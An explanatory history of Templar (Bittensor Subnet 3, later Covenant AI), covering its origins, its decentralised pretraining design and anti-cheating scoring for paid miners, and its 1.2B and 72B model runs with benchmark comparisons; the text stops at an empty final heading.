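# Templar, Bittensor's Subnet 3, and Covenant AI: a history

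## How did Templar begin, and who was behind it?

Templar is a project for training large language models over the internet on strangers' computers, whose owners earn cryptocurrency for the work. It began in October 2024 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI-related work in its own token, TAO. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One* explains that the team added two more projects during 2025 and took the name Covenant AI. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the team's model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team left Bittensor in April 2026 after its founder, Samuel Dare, fell out with the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported. Some of what people now say about Templar's beginnings comes from that quarrel and from people with money in the network.

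### Pretraining, and why it usually happens in one building

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The model works through an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters until it gets good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is a number for how badly it predicts. Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues (2024), in *LLM pretraining*, give the usual formula:

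H = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x_t)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the sum runs over T predictions. A perfect predictor would score zero. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training changes the parameters in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

When several machines train one model together, each works on its own share of the text and then proposes a change to the common model. That proposed change is a pseudo-gradient. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, which was Templar's first paper, write the joint update as

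θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α Σ w_k Δ_k

where θ is the full set of parameters, Δ_k is the pseudo-gradient from participant k, w_k is the weight it receives and α is the size of the step. Everyone applies the same sum, so everyone starts the next round with the same model.

Getting all those Δs to everyone is difficult. Each Δ has as many entries as the model has parameters, so for a model of 1.2 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, it takes up 2.4 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second needs more than five minutes to send it, and has to do so once per round for thousands of rounds. Assuming the same speed, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the naive method would need 5,000 years to train a model of 671 billion parameters. Links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster, so companies put their chips side by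 side.

They also need a lot of chips. Macrocosmos and colleagues cite 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 time for training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Very few organisations can pay for that, and Templar and its neighbours on Bittensor all start from this complaint.

### How Bittensor pays for work

Steeves, who goes by "Const" online, launched the OpenTensor Foundation and started Bittensor in 2021, according to *Const on Building the "Monetary Computer" for AI* in TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site for people who follow the token. The network consists of numbered subnets. Each subnet's owner sets its task and scoring rules, and miners do the work. Validators stake tokens and score the miners, and a procedure called Yuma Consensus merges the validators' scores into one set of payments. Most subnets are permissionless, meaning anyone with suitable hardware can join without approval or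 an identity check.

The payments are newly issued tokens, called emissions, much like the new bitcoin that Bitcoin miners receive. A subnet can therefore spend heavily on computing before it has any customers.

The way the network divides emissions among subnets has changed. In 2024 validators had a large say in it. Sami Kassab and Seth Bloomberg of Crucible Labs, which ran a validator, surveyed the training subnets that December, partly to decide where to direct emissions. *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets* (Kassab and Bloomberg, 2024) contains the best early description of Templar. In early 2025 Bittensor introduced dTAO, a system that gave every subnet its own alpha token, which people buy and sell against TAO. Buying a subnet's alpha raises its share of emissions and selling lowers it, so a subnet's income came to depend on what traders thought of it.

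Templar started before dTAO launched. TAO Times' *Cheaters Begone!*, a newsletter issue from December 2024, still described dTAO features as upcoming. For its first months, Templar had no token to speculate on. By the time of the 2026 dispute it had one, and both Dare and Steeves had held it.

### The registration of Subnet 3

Kassab and Bloomberg date Templar's registration of Subnet 3 to 31 October 2024. Taostats' *Subnet 3 (gamma)* (2024), a directory entry from April, lists an earlier holder, MyShell, a company that used the subnet to develop text-to-speech models. MyShell was still updating the subnet's public leaderboard on 6 September, so the slot probably changed hands in the next eight weeks. Bittensor limits the number of subnets, and under the rules that TAO Daily's *Bittensor Reinstates Subnet Registration and Deregistration* describes, a new registration at the limit replaces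 the weakest subnet that is past its protected first months. MyShell may well have lost its place that way. Material about "Subnet 3" from before the autumn of 2024 concerns speech synthesis, not Templar.

Kassab and Bloomberg name one person behind the new subnet, Samuel Dare. He came to the project from Steeves's organisation, the OpenTensor Foundation, where he had been blockchain lead. Before that he had co-founded Khalani, which built an "intents" protocol (users state the result they want and leave others to work out the transactions), and served as chief technology officer of Akropolis, which built decentralised-finance software. These were all blockchain jobs, and the machine-learning research in Templar's papers would need other people as well.

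### Who built the first version?

Dare was the public face of Templar from the start, but he very likely did not write its first version.

The claim became contentious in April 2026. Within hours of Dare announcing his departure, the owner of Subnet 51, who uses the name Fish, said that Steeves had built the first version of Templar and handed it over. According to Fish's account in TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, Steeves also found developers for Dare, gave him start-up funds and let him have the owner key, the cryptographic key that controls a subnet, for free. Will Squires, co-founder of Macrocosmos, which runs Subnet 9, said in TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* that Steeves had funded Templar, paid for its first website, written its first incentive and hired its first team members.

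Fish and Squires were less independent than TAO Daily made them out to be. Both owned subnets in a market that had just lost an estimated $300 million because of Dare's exit, and both had ties to Steeves. Squires had worked at the OpenTensor Foundation. Macrocosmos wrote its 2024 paper on Subnet 9 with Steeves and the company Datura, and TAO Times' *New Housing Market Subnet* linked Fish to Datura in September 2024.

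Dare's own account is better evidence. Before the break, he and Steeves presented the 72B model together in a Covenant AI broadcast, where Dare recalled that Steeves had built the first version of the system. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF* reports this in paraphrase, and carelessly gives the model's training data as 1.1 billion tokens when the figure was about 1.1 trillion. Still, Dare had no dispute to win at that point, and his concession matches what his critics said afterwards.

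The rest of the record is consistent with this but doesn't prove much. Templar's first paper lists Steeves as an author, affiliated with the OpenTensor Foundation. His 2024 talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Incentivizing Collaborative AI*, presented a framework for training models across a network of paid contributors, though the abstract does not mention Templar. He also wrote this kind of code himself. His *Swarm9*, a small undated prototype for splitting one model across paid miners, used the same brand of cloud storage as Templar.

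Templar's own code history is less helpful. Exceeds AI's machine-written summary of one programmer's contributions begins in November 2024, after the registration. It shows one account working that month on both Templar and three of the foundation's code repositories, which suggests that the two groups of programmers overlapped.

The claim about early funding comes from Fish and Squires, and the claim that the owner key was transferred for free comes from Fish alone. Authorship of a first version is also weak evidence of who did the later work. In TAO Daily's *OUTsider INsights #10* on 30 March 2026, ten days before the break, Steeves gave Dare and his team "full credit" for the big training run.

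### The researchers

Four of the first paper's six authors worked at Templar: Joel Lidin and Amir Sarfi (listed first), Evangelos Pappas, and Dare. The other two were Steeves and Eugene Belilovsky, an academic at Concordia University and at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. The later *Covenant-72B* lists Erfan Miahi, Quentin Anthony, and a second academic collaborator, Benjamin Thérien, among its authors. Templar had university researchers on its papers from the start, which was very unusual for a crypto project.

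### One shared model or many competing ones

Bittensor already had a pretraining subnet when Templar arrived, and it worked on the opposite principle. On Subnet 9, each miner trained a complete model alone and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Validators downloaded the models, tested them on random samples from a huge public text collection, and counted how often each model beat each of the others. Macrocosmos and colleagues converted these win rates into pay with a softmax function:

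share_i = e^(R_i/T) / Σ e^(R_j/T)

R_i is the fraction of comparisons that model i won, and they set T, the "temperature", to 0.01. At that setting, a lead of three percentage points in win rate multiplies a miner's pay by about twenty. The miner with the best model received 96% of the total. Every upload was public, so a newer model also had to beat an older one by a fixed margin. Without that rule, a miner could have downloaded the leading model, changed it slightly and collected the pay.

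Macrocosmos and colleagues report that the subnet's best entries at 700 million and 7 billion parameters outperformed the comparable gpt2-large and falcon-7b, both older open models. But the contest never pooled miners' computers, so no entry could be bigger than a single miner could afford to train. Every loser paid for a whole training run and got almost nothing back. Kassab and Bloomberg counted six miners on the subnet in December 2024.

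Templar had all its miners work on one model, which others on Bittensor had tried before. Ecosyste.ms' *DistributedTraining* catalogues code from the first half of 2024 for Hivetrain, a Subnet 25 project that combined miners' work by averaging it. Subnet 38, led by Karim Foda and Mikkel Loose, registered on 4 September 2024, eight weeks before Templar. By December it was training a model with 1 billion parameters, while Templar's had 1.2 billion.

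Subnet 38 differed from Templar mainly in how the miners communicated. Its miners sent their gradients directly to one another using a method called butterfly all-reduce. In a group of n miners, each splits its gradient into n pieces and sends one piece to each of the others. Each miner then averages one piece for the whole group and sends the result back. This requires much less traffic than having every miner send its full gradient to every other, and no outside company is needed to relay the data. However, it depends on every miner in the group taking part on time. The subnet's team, Distributed Training, considered this step the most unstable part of the process. To deal with this, the team banned miners who sent gradients late or for the wrong model, and used local gradients in place of the missing ones.

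Two companies outside Bittensor had trained much larger models. Nous Research had just finished one of 15 billion parameters and Prime Intellect one of 10 billion, both using approved, unpaid participants. Kassab and Bloomberg nevertheless thought the Bittensor designs were "likely more solid", because they had to withstand miners who would cheat for money. This was still a hope at the end of 2024, when the subnets were two or three months old, and the analysts' firm had a stake in the network. They had a stronger case for preferring shared training to contests. They argued that shared training could draw on more computers and exposed each miner to less risk. Macrocosmos came to agree. Its *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) replaced the contest on Subnet 9 with a single model whose layers are divided among the miners, who are paid in proportion to the work they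 do. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a later run on that system at 100 billion parameters.

### The first design

In the version that Kassab and Bloomberg saw, each Templar miner kept a copy of the model and trained it on an assigned part of the data. While training, the miner continually uploaded randomly chosen, compressed slices of its model to a "bucket" on R2, Cloudflare's cloud storage service. Other miners downloaded slices as needed to keep their own copies in sync. According to TAO Daily's account of the broadcast, this early system resembled SPARTA, a method from the company Exo Labs in which machines average a small random portion of their parameters at a time.

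If a slice held one hundredth of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the upload would shrink from 2.4 gigabytes to 24 megabytes and take about three seconds on the same home line. Because slices were chosen at random, they would eventually cover every parameter over many exchanges. But miners sent them constantly, and Kassab and Bloomberg singled out the high communication overhead this caused. Most other distributed training methods avoid this overhead by exchanging updates at intervals.

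The buckets involved a trade-off too, and Templar kept them in its later designs. Miners behind firewalls did not have to connect to one another directly, and every upload carried a reliable timestamp. But the system could be only as dependable as the cloud provider, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. This dependence was awkward for a project whose selling point was independence from big technology companies.

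The weakest part was probably the scoring. Validators computed gradients themselves and ranked miners by comparing the miners' gradients with their own. This can catch a miner who has done no work, but it also penalises one who has found a better way to train, because those gradients differ from the validator's too. Lidin and colleagues raise this objection to recomputation schemes in general. By the time of their May 2025 paper, Templar's validators were instead using a system called Gauntlet, which measured how much each miner's pseudo-gradient lowered the loss.

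## How did Templar train its first model with unvetted participants?

Paying strangers for pseudo-gradients gives them a reason to fake the work. This was easy to try on Templar because each miner published the read key for its storage bucket on the blockchain, so anyone could use it. A miner could download someone else's pseudo-gradient and upload it as its own before the round closed, or register several times and submit the same work under each registration. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the subnet, describes miners who worked well until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept earning rewards from that score.

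Honest miners could do damage too. A miner that fell a few rounds behind would keep training an outdated copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues worried that miners might also accidentally make their updates worse by changing their code to earn more. Because all the updates went into one shared model, one miner's mistake could spoil everyone's copy.

### The Christmas Day attack

According to Learn Bittensor, someone discovered on Christmas Day that they could disrupt the entire subnet by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. The developers stayed awake for 48 hours fixing it. Values that large would overwhelm a plain average. If fourteen miners propose changing a parameter by 0.01 and a fifteenth proposes 1,000, the average is about 67.

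The guide names no source and gives no year, but the Christmas was almost certainly in 2024. Templar registered its subnet in October 2024. The guide calls the 1.2B run recent and a model with 8 billion parameters a future plan, and by September 2025 the team had moved on to 72 billion.

It is harder to check whether the attack happened quite as described. Lidin and colleagues don't mention a Christmas attack, but they give the same example of what one hostile miner can do, a pseudo-gradient of "excessively large magnitude". The guide refers to pseudo-gradients, whereas on 9 December Kassab and Bloomberg described miners exchanging slices of the model. Either the team changed the design in the next two weeks, or the guide uses later terms for the earlier system.

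By the time of the May 2025 paper, Templar had two defences against oversized updates. Everyone rescaled each miner's contribution to the same overall size before averaging, so multiplying an update by a million had no effect. After averaging, they kept only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moved up or down by the same small step α. Lidin and colleagues report that the rescaling greatly reduced the harm from bad miners. It didn't slow training in simulations where everybody cooperated.

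### Why every miner had to hold the same model

An early version of Templar let the miners' and validators' copies of the model drift apart. That version very likely used the slice design, in which copies matched only approximately. When drift is allowed, miners with slow connections don't hold up the others, and a miner can keep training while it uploads.

Letting the miners' copies of the model drift apart made scoring unreliable, however. A validator judges an update by trying it on its own copy. If the miner's copy is different, a bad result could mean either poor work or good work on a slightly different model. Lidin and colleagues found these cases hard to tell apart, so they stopped allowing drift and required everyone to begin each round with identical parameters. This left hardware idle because, as Learn Bittensor notes, miners had to finish one step before they could start the next.

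### One round of Gauntlet

Training ran in rounds of fixed length (84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor). At the start of each round, each miner received its own randomly chosen portion of the training text. It had to train on that portion and could also train on as much other text as its hardware could handle.

The miner then compressed its result with DeMo, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the model) from Nous Research. The miner keeps a running total of its gradients. Each round, it shrinks the old total slightly, adds the new gradient, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of waves and is also used in JPEG images. It sends only the largest wave coefficients and subtracts what it sent from the total. The rest stays in the total and may be sent in a later round, so compression mostly just delays information.

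Miners had to upload during a short "put window" at the end of the round. Validators used the cloud provider's timestamps and the blockchain's clock to check when each upload arrived, and ignored any that were early or late.

**Fast checks.** Validators first ran some cheap tests on a large group of miners. Did the miner upload anything, was it on time, and was it in the right format? Each miner also sent two parameter values from every tensor (a block of the model's parameters), and the validator compared these N values with its own:

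SyncScore = (1/αN) Σ |θ_validator − θ_miner|

Every update moves every parameter by exactly α, so dividing the difference in parameters by α gives a rough count of how many updates behind the miner is. The limit was 3. The count is rough because a parameter that moves up and then down again ends where it started.

Failing any of these checks multiplied part of the miner's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduced that part to 24% of its original value.

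**The effect on the loss.** The main test asked whether the update made the model better:

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

L(θ) is the model's loss on a small random batch of text, and L(θ − βΔ) is its loss on the same batch after the validator applies the miner's pseudo-gradient Δ. A positive score means the update lowered the loss. Lidin and colleagues set β below the normal step size α because one miner's update is noisier than an average of fifteen. With larger steps, decent updates were more likely to get negative scores, and the rankings became inconsistent.

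Unlike the earlier comparison of gradients, this rewards a miner who finds a better way to train.

**Catching copies.** A copied pseudo-gradient lowers the loss as well as the original does, so LossScore alone can't expose a copier. Validators therefore calculated the score twice, once on the text assigned to that miner and once on random text, and kept a running average of which was higher:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore_assigned − LossScore_random)

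Here γ sets how much the past counts, and the sign is +1 or −1. An update tends to fit the text that produced it slightly better than other text, so an honest miner collects mostly +1s and its μ rises. A copier's update came from somebody else's text, so it fits the copier's assigned text no better than it fits random text. The +1s and −1s roughly cancel, and μ stays near zero.

The same test should catch someone who uploads identical work under several registrations, since each registration has a different assignment. It may not catch someone who trains one update on the text assigned to all their registrations and submits it under each. Lidin and colleagues don't discuss that case.

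Validators could run the full test on only five miners per round. Templar's model card lists a maximum of 250 registered miners. With every place filled, each miner would be tested about once every 50 rounds, or every 70 minutes at 84 seconds a round.

LossScore also fluctuated from round to round, even for a miner whose behavior didn't change. Rankings within a round were more informative, and miners who had processed more data generally placed higher. So the validators treated each group of five as a match and used OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to turn the results into a long-term rating.

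**Payment.** A miner's final score was its OpenSkill rating multiplied by μ, which left a suspected copier with close to nothing. Validators converted the scores s into shares of the pay as follows:

share_i = (s_i − s_min)² / Σ (s_j − s_min)²

Suppose three miners score 10, 6 and 2. Subtracting the lowest score leaves 8, 4 and 0, and squaring gives 64, 16 and 0. The miners receive 80%, 20% and nothing. Without squaring, the split would be 67% to 33%.

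Lidin and colleagues chose the square to encourage people to put all their hardware behind one registration. Two registrations that each beat the lowest score by half as much as a single strong one earn about half as much in total. Someone with ten GPUs (the chips that do the training) should therefore earn more by combining them than by posing as ten people.

Only the 15 highest-scoring miners contributed to each model update, each with a weight of 1/15. Everyone downloaded those miners' pseudo-gradients, combined them in the same way and began the next round.

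The remaining miners still received pay according to their scores. With 250 registered, at least 94% would have contributed nothing to the model in a given round, so some of the emissions paid for computing that Templar never used. Validators ran the fast checks on the current top 15 every round, and when one failed repeatedly, a miner from this reserve was ready to replace it.

### The 1.2B run

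The team released its first model as TEMPLAR I, which Lidin and colleagues call TEMPLAR-1B. It has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained for 20,000 rounds, which would take a little over 19 days if every round lasted 84 seconds. The team trained it on FineWebEdu, a public collection of web pages filtered for educational content. *Distributed Training*, the TAO Times newsletter issue that covered the paper's release, reported that training used more than 200 GPUs.

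This was probably not the team's first attempt. Kassab and Bloomberg had seen a 1.2-billion-parameter model training under the old design the previous December, and Templar Research later called TEMPLAR I "our first successful fully permissionless run".

Anyone could take part, but it was hard to keep a place. Learn Bittensor lists H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, as a requirement and warns that miners who ran the supplied code unchanged would lose their places. The best miners could earn up to 28 TAO a day.

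For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a second model of about the same size in the usual centralised way with AdamW, the standard optimizer. They also included the published scores of a model from the DeMo researchers. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and ARC-E consists of easy school science questions. The scores are percentages.

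| Model | Training text | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPLAR-1B | FineWebEdu | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW baseline | FineWebEdu | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo 1B | Dolma | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

TEMPLAR-1B essentially tied with the AdamW model, and both clearly beat the DeMo model by similar margins. TEMPLAR-1B and the AdamW model were trained on FineWebEdu, while the DeMo model was trained on a different dataset, so the difference in training data could easily explain the gap.

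The tie with AdamW is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much text Templar's miners processed. The supplied code aimed at about 400,000 tokens per miner per round. At that rate, fifteen miners would process 120 billion tokens over 20,000 rounds, the same amount the AdamW model got. But the miners sent back only pseudo-gradients, which don't reveal how much text was processed, and one H100 could process more than the default amount in a round. If the total was 200 billion tokens, Templar needed two thirds more text than AdamW to reach the same scores, while if it was 100 billion, Templar needed less.

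The true figure was probably above 120 billion, because miners earned more for processing more and the default code wasn't enough to stay registered. TEMPLAR-1B's loss also fell faster than the baseline's in the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues attribute to miners processing extra data or tuning their settings. They therefore claim only that the model is competitive "on a per-iteration basis", meaning for the same number of rounds. The claim is fair, but it doesn't show that the network used data or computing as efficiently as a data centre would.

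The team partly fixed this in later runs. According to Templar Research, when miners get faster, the team gives them less time to process data, which keeps the actual number of tokens closer to the estimate.

Lidin and colleagues also tested the rating system in a small simulation with three miners. One processed the normal 400,000 tokens per round, one processed 800,000, and one paused for three rounds early on and then continued from its outdated model. The LossScores were very noisy, but the miner that processed more tokens soon had the highest rating, and the delayed miner fell behind. The simulation didn't include a copier, so the case for the copying test rests on the reasoning behind it.

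### What still depended on trust

Gauntlet could lower a miner's score only after the miner had misbehaved. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single harmful update can get into the model before its sender loses its place, and that some malicious behaviour may escape detection. Rescaling limited the effect of any one update. But the fast checks that the top 15 faced every round didn't measure an update's quality, so a trusted miner that began sending harmful updates in the correct format might have continued for dozens of rounds before its turn came for the full test.

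Besides the cloud provider, the run depended heavily on one validator. Several validators scored the miners, but the one with the most tokens staked had two other jobs. It published the list of the top 15 miners, and it supplied the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that new and restarting miners loaded. Miners could in principle ignore the list, but their models would then have drifted from the validator's and their pay would have fallen. Although anyone could join the run, this validator therefore decided whose work went into the model. Lidin and colleagues describe its role as a simplification that later versions could remove. In its post on the 72B run, Templar Research still assigned the checkpoints to the validator with the largest stake, "or the most trustworthy one".

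### Was it the first?

Lidin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs was "the first truly permissionless pre-training LLM run". After its release in May 2025, the paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, which Templar Research identifies as the one on optimization, and in the proceedings of DAI 2025, a conference on distributed artificial intelligence. Workshop papers generally get a lighter review than those in the main NeurIPS conference, and reviewers rarely investigate claims to be first anyway.

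Volunteers had pretrained language models over the internet before. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes sahajBERT, a Bengali model that 40 volunteers trained in eight days on 91 devices. But the model had only 17 million parameters, and the volunteers were unpaid and had to be on an approved list.

Lidin and colleagues, like Kassab and Bloomberg, class Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter run with those that vetted their contributors, although its announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone to contribute compute".

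The harder cases are on Bittensor itself. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* reports that by August 2024, paid and unvetted miners on Subnet 9 had pretrained models of 700 million to 14 billion parameters. This contradicts the claim unless "run" means many miners training one model together, which is clearly what Lidin and colleagues meant.

Subnet 38, which registered before Templar, also did this with permissionless access, so Templar may not have been the first to start such a run. Templar has a much stronger claim to being the first to finish one and publish the model with a full account of the method.

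## How did the project get from 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters?

For much of 2025, the team ran its system on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, still using unvetted miners on Bittensor. A 72-billion-parameter model was harder to train mainly because of communication, since its pseudo-gradients had sixty times as many entries as TEMPLAR I's.

The team published its solution in August 2025. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which miners exchange small, compressed updates at long intervals. The team had already used it on Bittensor for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The 72B run began on 12 September, and the first checkpoint came out that autumn.

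TAO Daily's *Templar Makes History with the World’s First 70B Decentralized Training Run*, which covered the launch, reported that the loss had fallen from 13 bits per byte of text to 4.2 in the first 24 rounds. At that point the model was probably still no better than random guessing. The finished model's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, and a model that treated all of them as equally likely would score about 4, assuming 4.5 bytes per token.

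The end of training is harder to date, but it came no later than 9 February 2026, when TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* was already online. Dora Noda (2026), a software engineer writing on a blockchain company's blog, gives 10 March, but according to the dates on the website Own Your Mind, that was the day the team posted the second version of its technical report, *Covenant-72B*. At launch, the team planned to train on 1.5 trillion tokens. By the first checkpoint the plan was at least 1.2 trillion, and the team's final estimate was about 1.1 trillion.

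### How SparseLoCo works

SparseLoCo combines two older methods. In DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, each participant takes many training steps alone before sharing the total change to the model, so messages are infrequent but very large. In DeMo, which Templar used for its first model, participants send small messages, but they send one after every step.

A round of the 72B run went like this:

1. Every miner started with the same parameters and took 30 training steps on its own text, using AdamW.
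2. It subtracted its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δ, was its pseudo-gradient.
3. It added the leftovers e from earlier rounds, after shrinking them by 5%: a = 0.95e + Δ.
4. It divided a into chunks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each, ignoring plus and minus signs.
5. It rounded each of those to a 2-bit value and uploaded them.
6. It subtracted what it had sent from a. The remainder became e for the next round.

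Everyone then subtracted the average of the selected pseudo-gradients from the shared model.

Each value sent also needs a label giving its position in the chunk. With 4,096 possible positions, the label takes 12 bits, so a chunk takes up

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is 146 times as many. (If the uncompressed numbers had 16 bits each, the saving would be 73-fold.) Most of the message consists of position labels. In theory they could shrink to 7.36 bits, but the team found that encoding them so tightly took too much extra work. For the whole model, a message comes to about 2 gigabytes instead of 291.

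As in DeMo, the leftovers let miners hold back most of the numbers, here more than 98%. If a parameter moves by one unit in the same direction every round, its total grows towards 20 units and may eventually be large enough to send.

The leftovers also serve as momentum, which optimizers commonly use to keep moving partly in their recent direction. DiLoCo depends on momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues removed it, the loss of a 512-million-parameter model rose from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo doesn't need a separate momentum term, and adding one raised its loss from 2.72 to 3.39.

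They compared the methods on models of that size, with eight workers and about 10 billion tokens:

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, sharing every step | 2,445 | 1.03 GB | 2.70 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 480 MB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 2,445 | 8.5 MB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.73 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 163 | 5.5 MB | 2.80 |

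When workers sent 3.12% of the values in each update, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending about a twenty-eighth as much data, and came close to ordinary AdamW. The 72B run sent 1.56%. Rounding the values to 2 bits barely affected the loss, but rounding to 1 bit raised it to 4.98. Sarfi and colleagues also dropped DeMo's discrete cosine transform because it slightly raised the loss when workers took many steps between exchanges.

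### Did communication really take only 70 seconds?

*Covenant-72B* reports 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, so miners spent 94.5% of the time training. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing, so its participants spent 82.1% of the time training. They also exchanged updates less often, every 100 steps.

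The 94.5% is the share of time the GPUs spent training, not the share of their computing capacity they used. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a miner doing the target amount of work ran its chips at about a quarter of their rated speed. Sarfi and colleagues assumed 40% in their projections.

The 70-second figure also conflicts with the team's description of a node that never exceeded 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. At those speeds, the 2-gigabyte upload alone takes 145 seconds, and downloading the contributions of 19 other miners takes ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a miner's eight GPUs, or if the team meant megabytes, but both papers give megabits for the whole node.

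Before the run started, Sarfi and colleagues had published the same 70-second figure, with the same limits, as a test result for a 70B model, so the later report may just repeat it. During the run, Templar Research put the communication overhead at 6%, which fits 70 seconds but could come from the same test. The mistake is more likely in the bandwidth figure. A miner would need more than 4 gigabits per second to download that much in 70 seconds.

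The run also had problems. Its 6,190 rounds, at 21 minutes each, would have taken 91 days and finished in mid-December if nothing had gone wrong. The validator sometimes ran out of memory, and miners then fell out of sync. Fewer miners took part than the schedule assumed, so the team held the AdamW step size constant for 13,500 steps to give the run more time. Later the loss stopped improving, and the team found that applying only 65% of each averaged update helped.

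### How good was the model?

The team compared the finished model with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in data centres. The data-centre models were K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. ARC-C consists of hard school science questions, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. All scores are percentages.

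| Model | Parameters | Tokens | ARC-C | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40B | 1.2T | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 1.1T | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65B | 1.4T | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70B | 2T | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is far ahead of the other two internet-trained models, but they were weak competition. INTELLECT-1 is a seventh of its size. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its maker, Nous Research, describes that run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as a test of whether the method worked at all.

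More impressively, Covenant-72B roughly matched the data-centre models with about 57% of the computing used to train LLaMA-2-70B and 88% of that used for K2, measured as parameters times tokens. It was slightly ahead on MMLU and behind on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The team thinks differences in data and training recipes explain most of the gaps, and acknowledges the comparison isn't fully controlled.

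Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU depended on a late change in its training data. For the last 14 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the total, the team switched from plain web text to a richer mix with instructions, code and mathematics. Before the switch, the model was behind both data-centre models on MMLU. Its MMLU score then rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its HellaSwag score fell slightly. Ending with a phase like this is legitimate and common in conventional runs, but it makes the lead weak evidence of how well training over the internet works.

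A checkpoint from the middle of the run allows a fairer comparison. Templar Research's *Covenant72B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, compares it with K2 after each had trained on 420 billion tokens. Covenant-72B scored 8 points higher on ARC-C, 1 point lower on HellaSwag and 2.5 points lower on MMLU. The two models performed comparably, though their training text still differed.

The team then trained a chat version itself, without the miners, on another 14.8 billion tokens. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the chat model scored 64.7, against 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for LLaMA-2-70B's. It also led on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 26.3. But it lost to K2 by 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On the reasoning test MuSR it scored 39.7, just below the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

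These baselines date from 2023 and 2024. *Own Your Mind* notes that two newer models of about the same size, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, score higher on MMLU. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes a much larger open model, with 535 billion parameters, that finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, sixteen times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

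Covenant-72B has also lost the size record for decentralised training. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest such run ever announced. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Macrocosmos trained it on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Even at full rated speed, those chips would take about a year to match the computing that went into Covenant-72B, so Templar's run almost certainly used more computing.

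### How open was the run?

Miners could join without approval, but each needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs that TAO Daily prices at $50 an hour for a set of eight. That is about $36,000 a month, with no guarantee of earning it back in emissions. If all the active miners rented at that price for 91 days, they spent roughly $2.7 million on hardware.

Noda nevertheless describes the miners as using "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections". The claim about home internet probably comes from the team's phrase "commodity internet", which means ordinary internet links rather than the special cables inside a data centre. Noda also says the run took place "without a single data center". The run had no central data centre, but machines like these almost always sit in data centres.

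On average, 24.4 miners submitted work each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions, below the team's cap of 20. Because the validator typically left submissions unused without reaching the cap, it was probably rejecting some for other reasons.

Participants contributed to the model under at least 70 different IDs over the whole run. The team calls this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an ID can change owners. But one person can also hold several IDs, so the number of people or companies could be well below 70.

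### Who can train large models this way?

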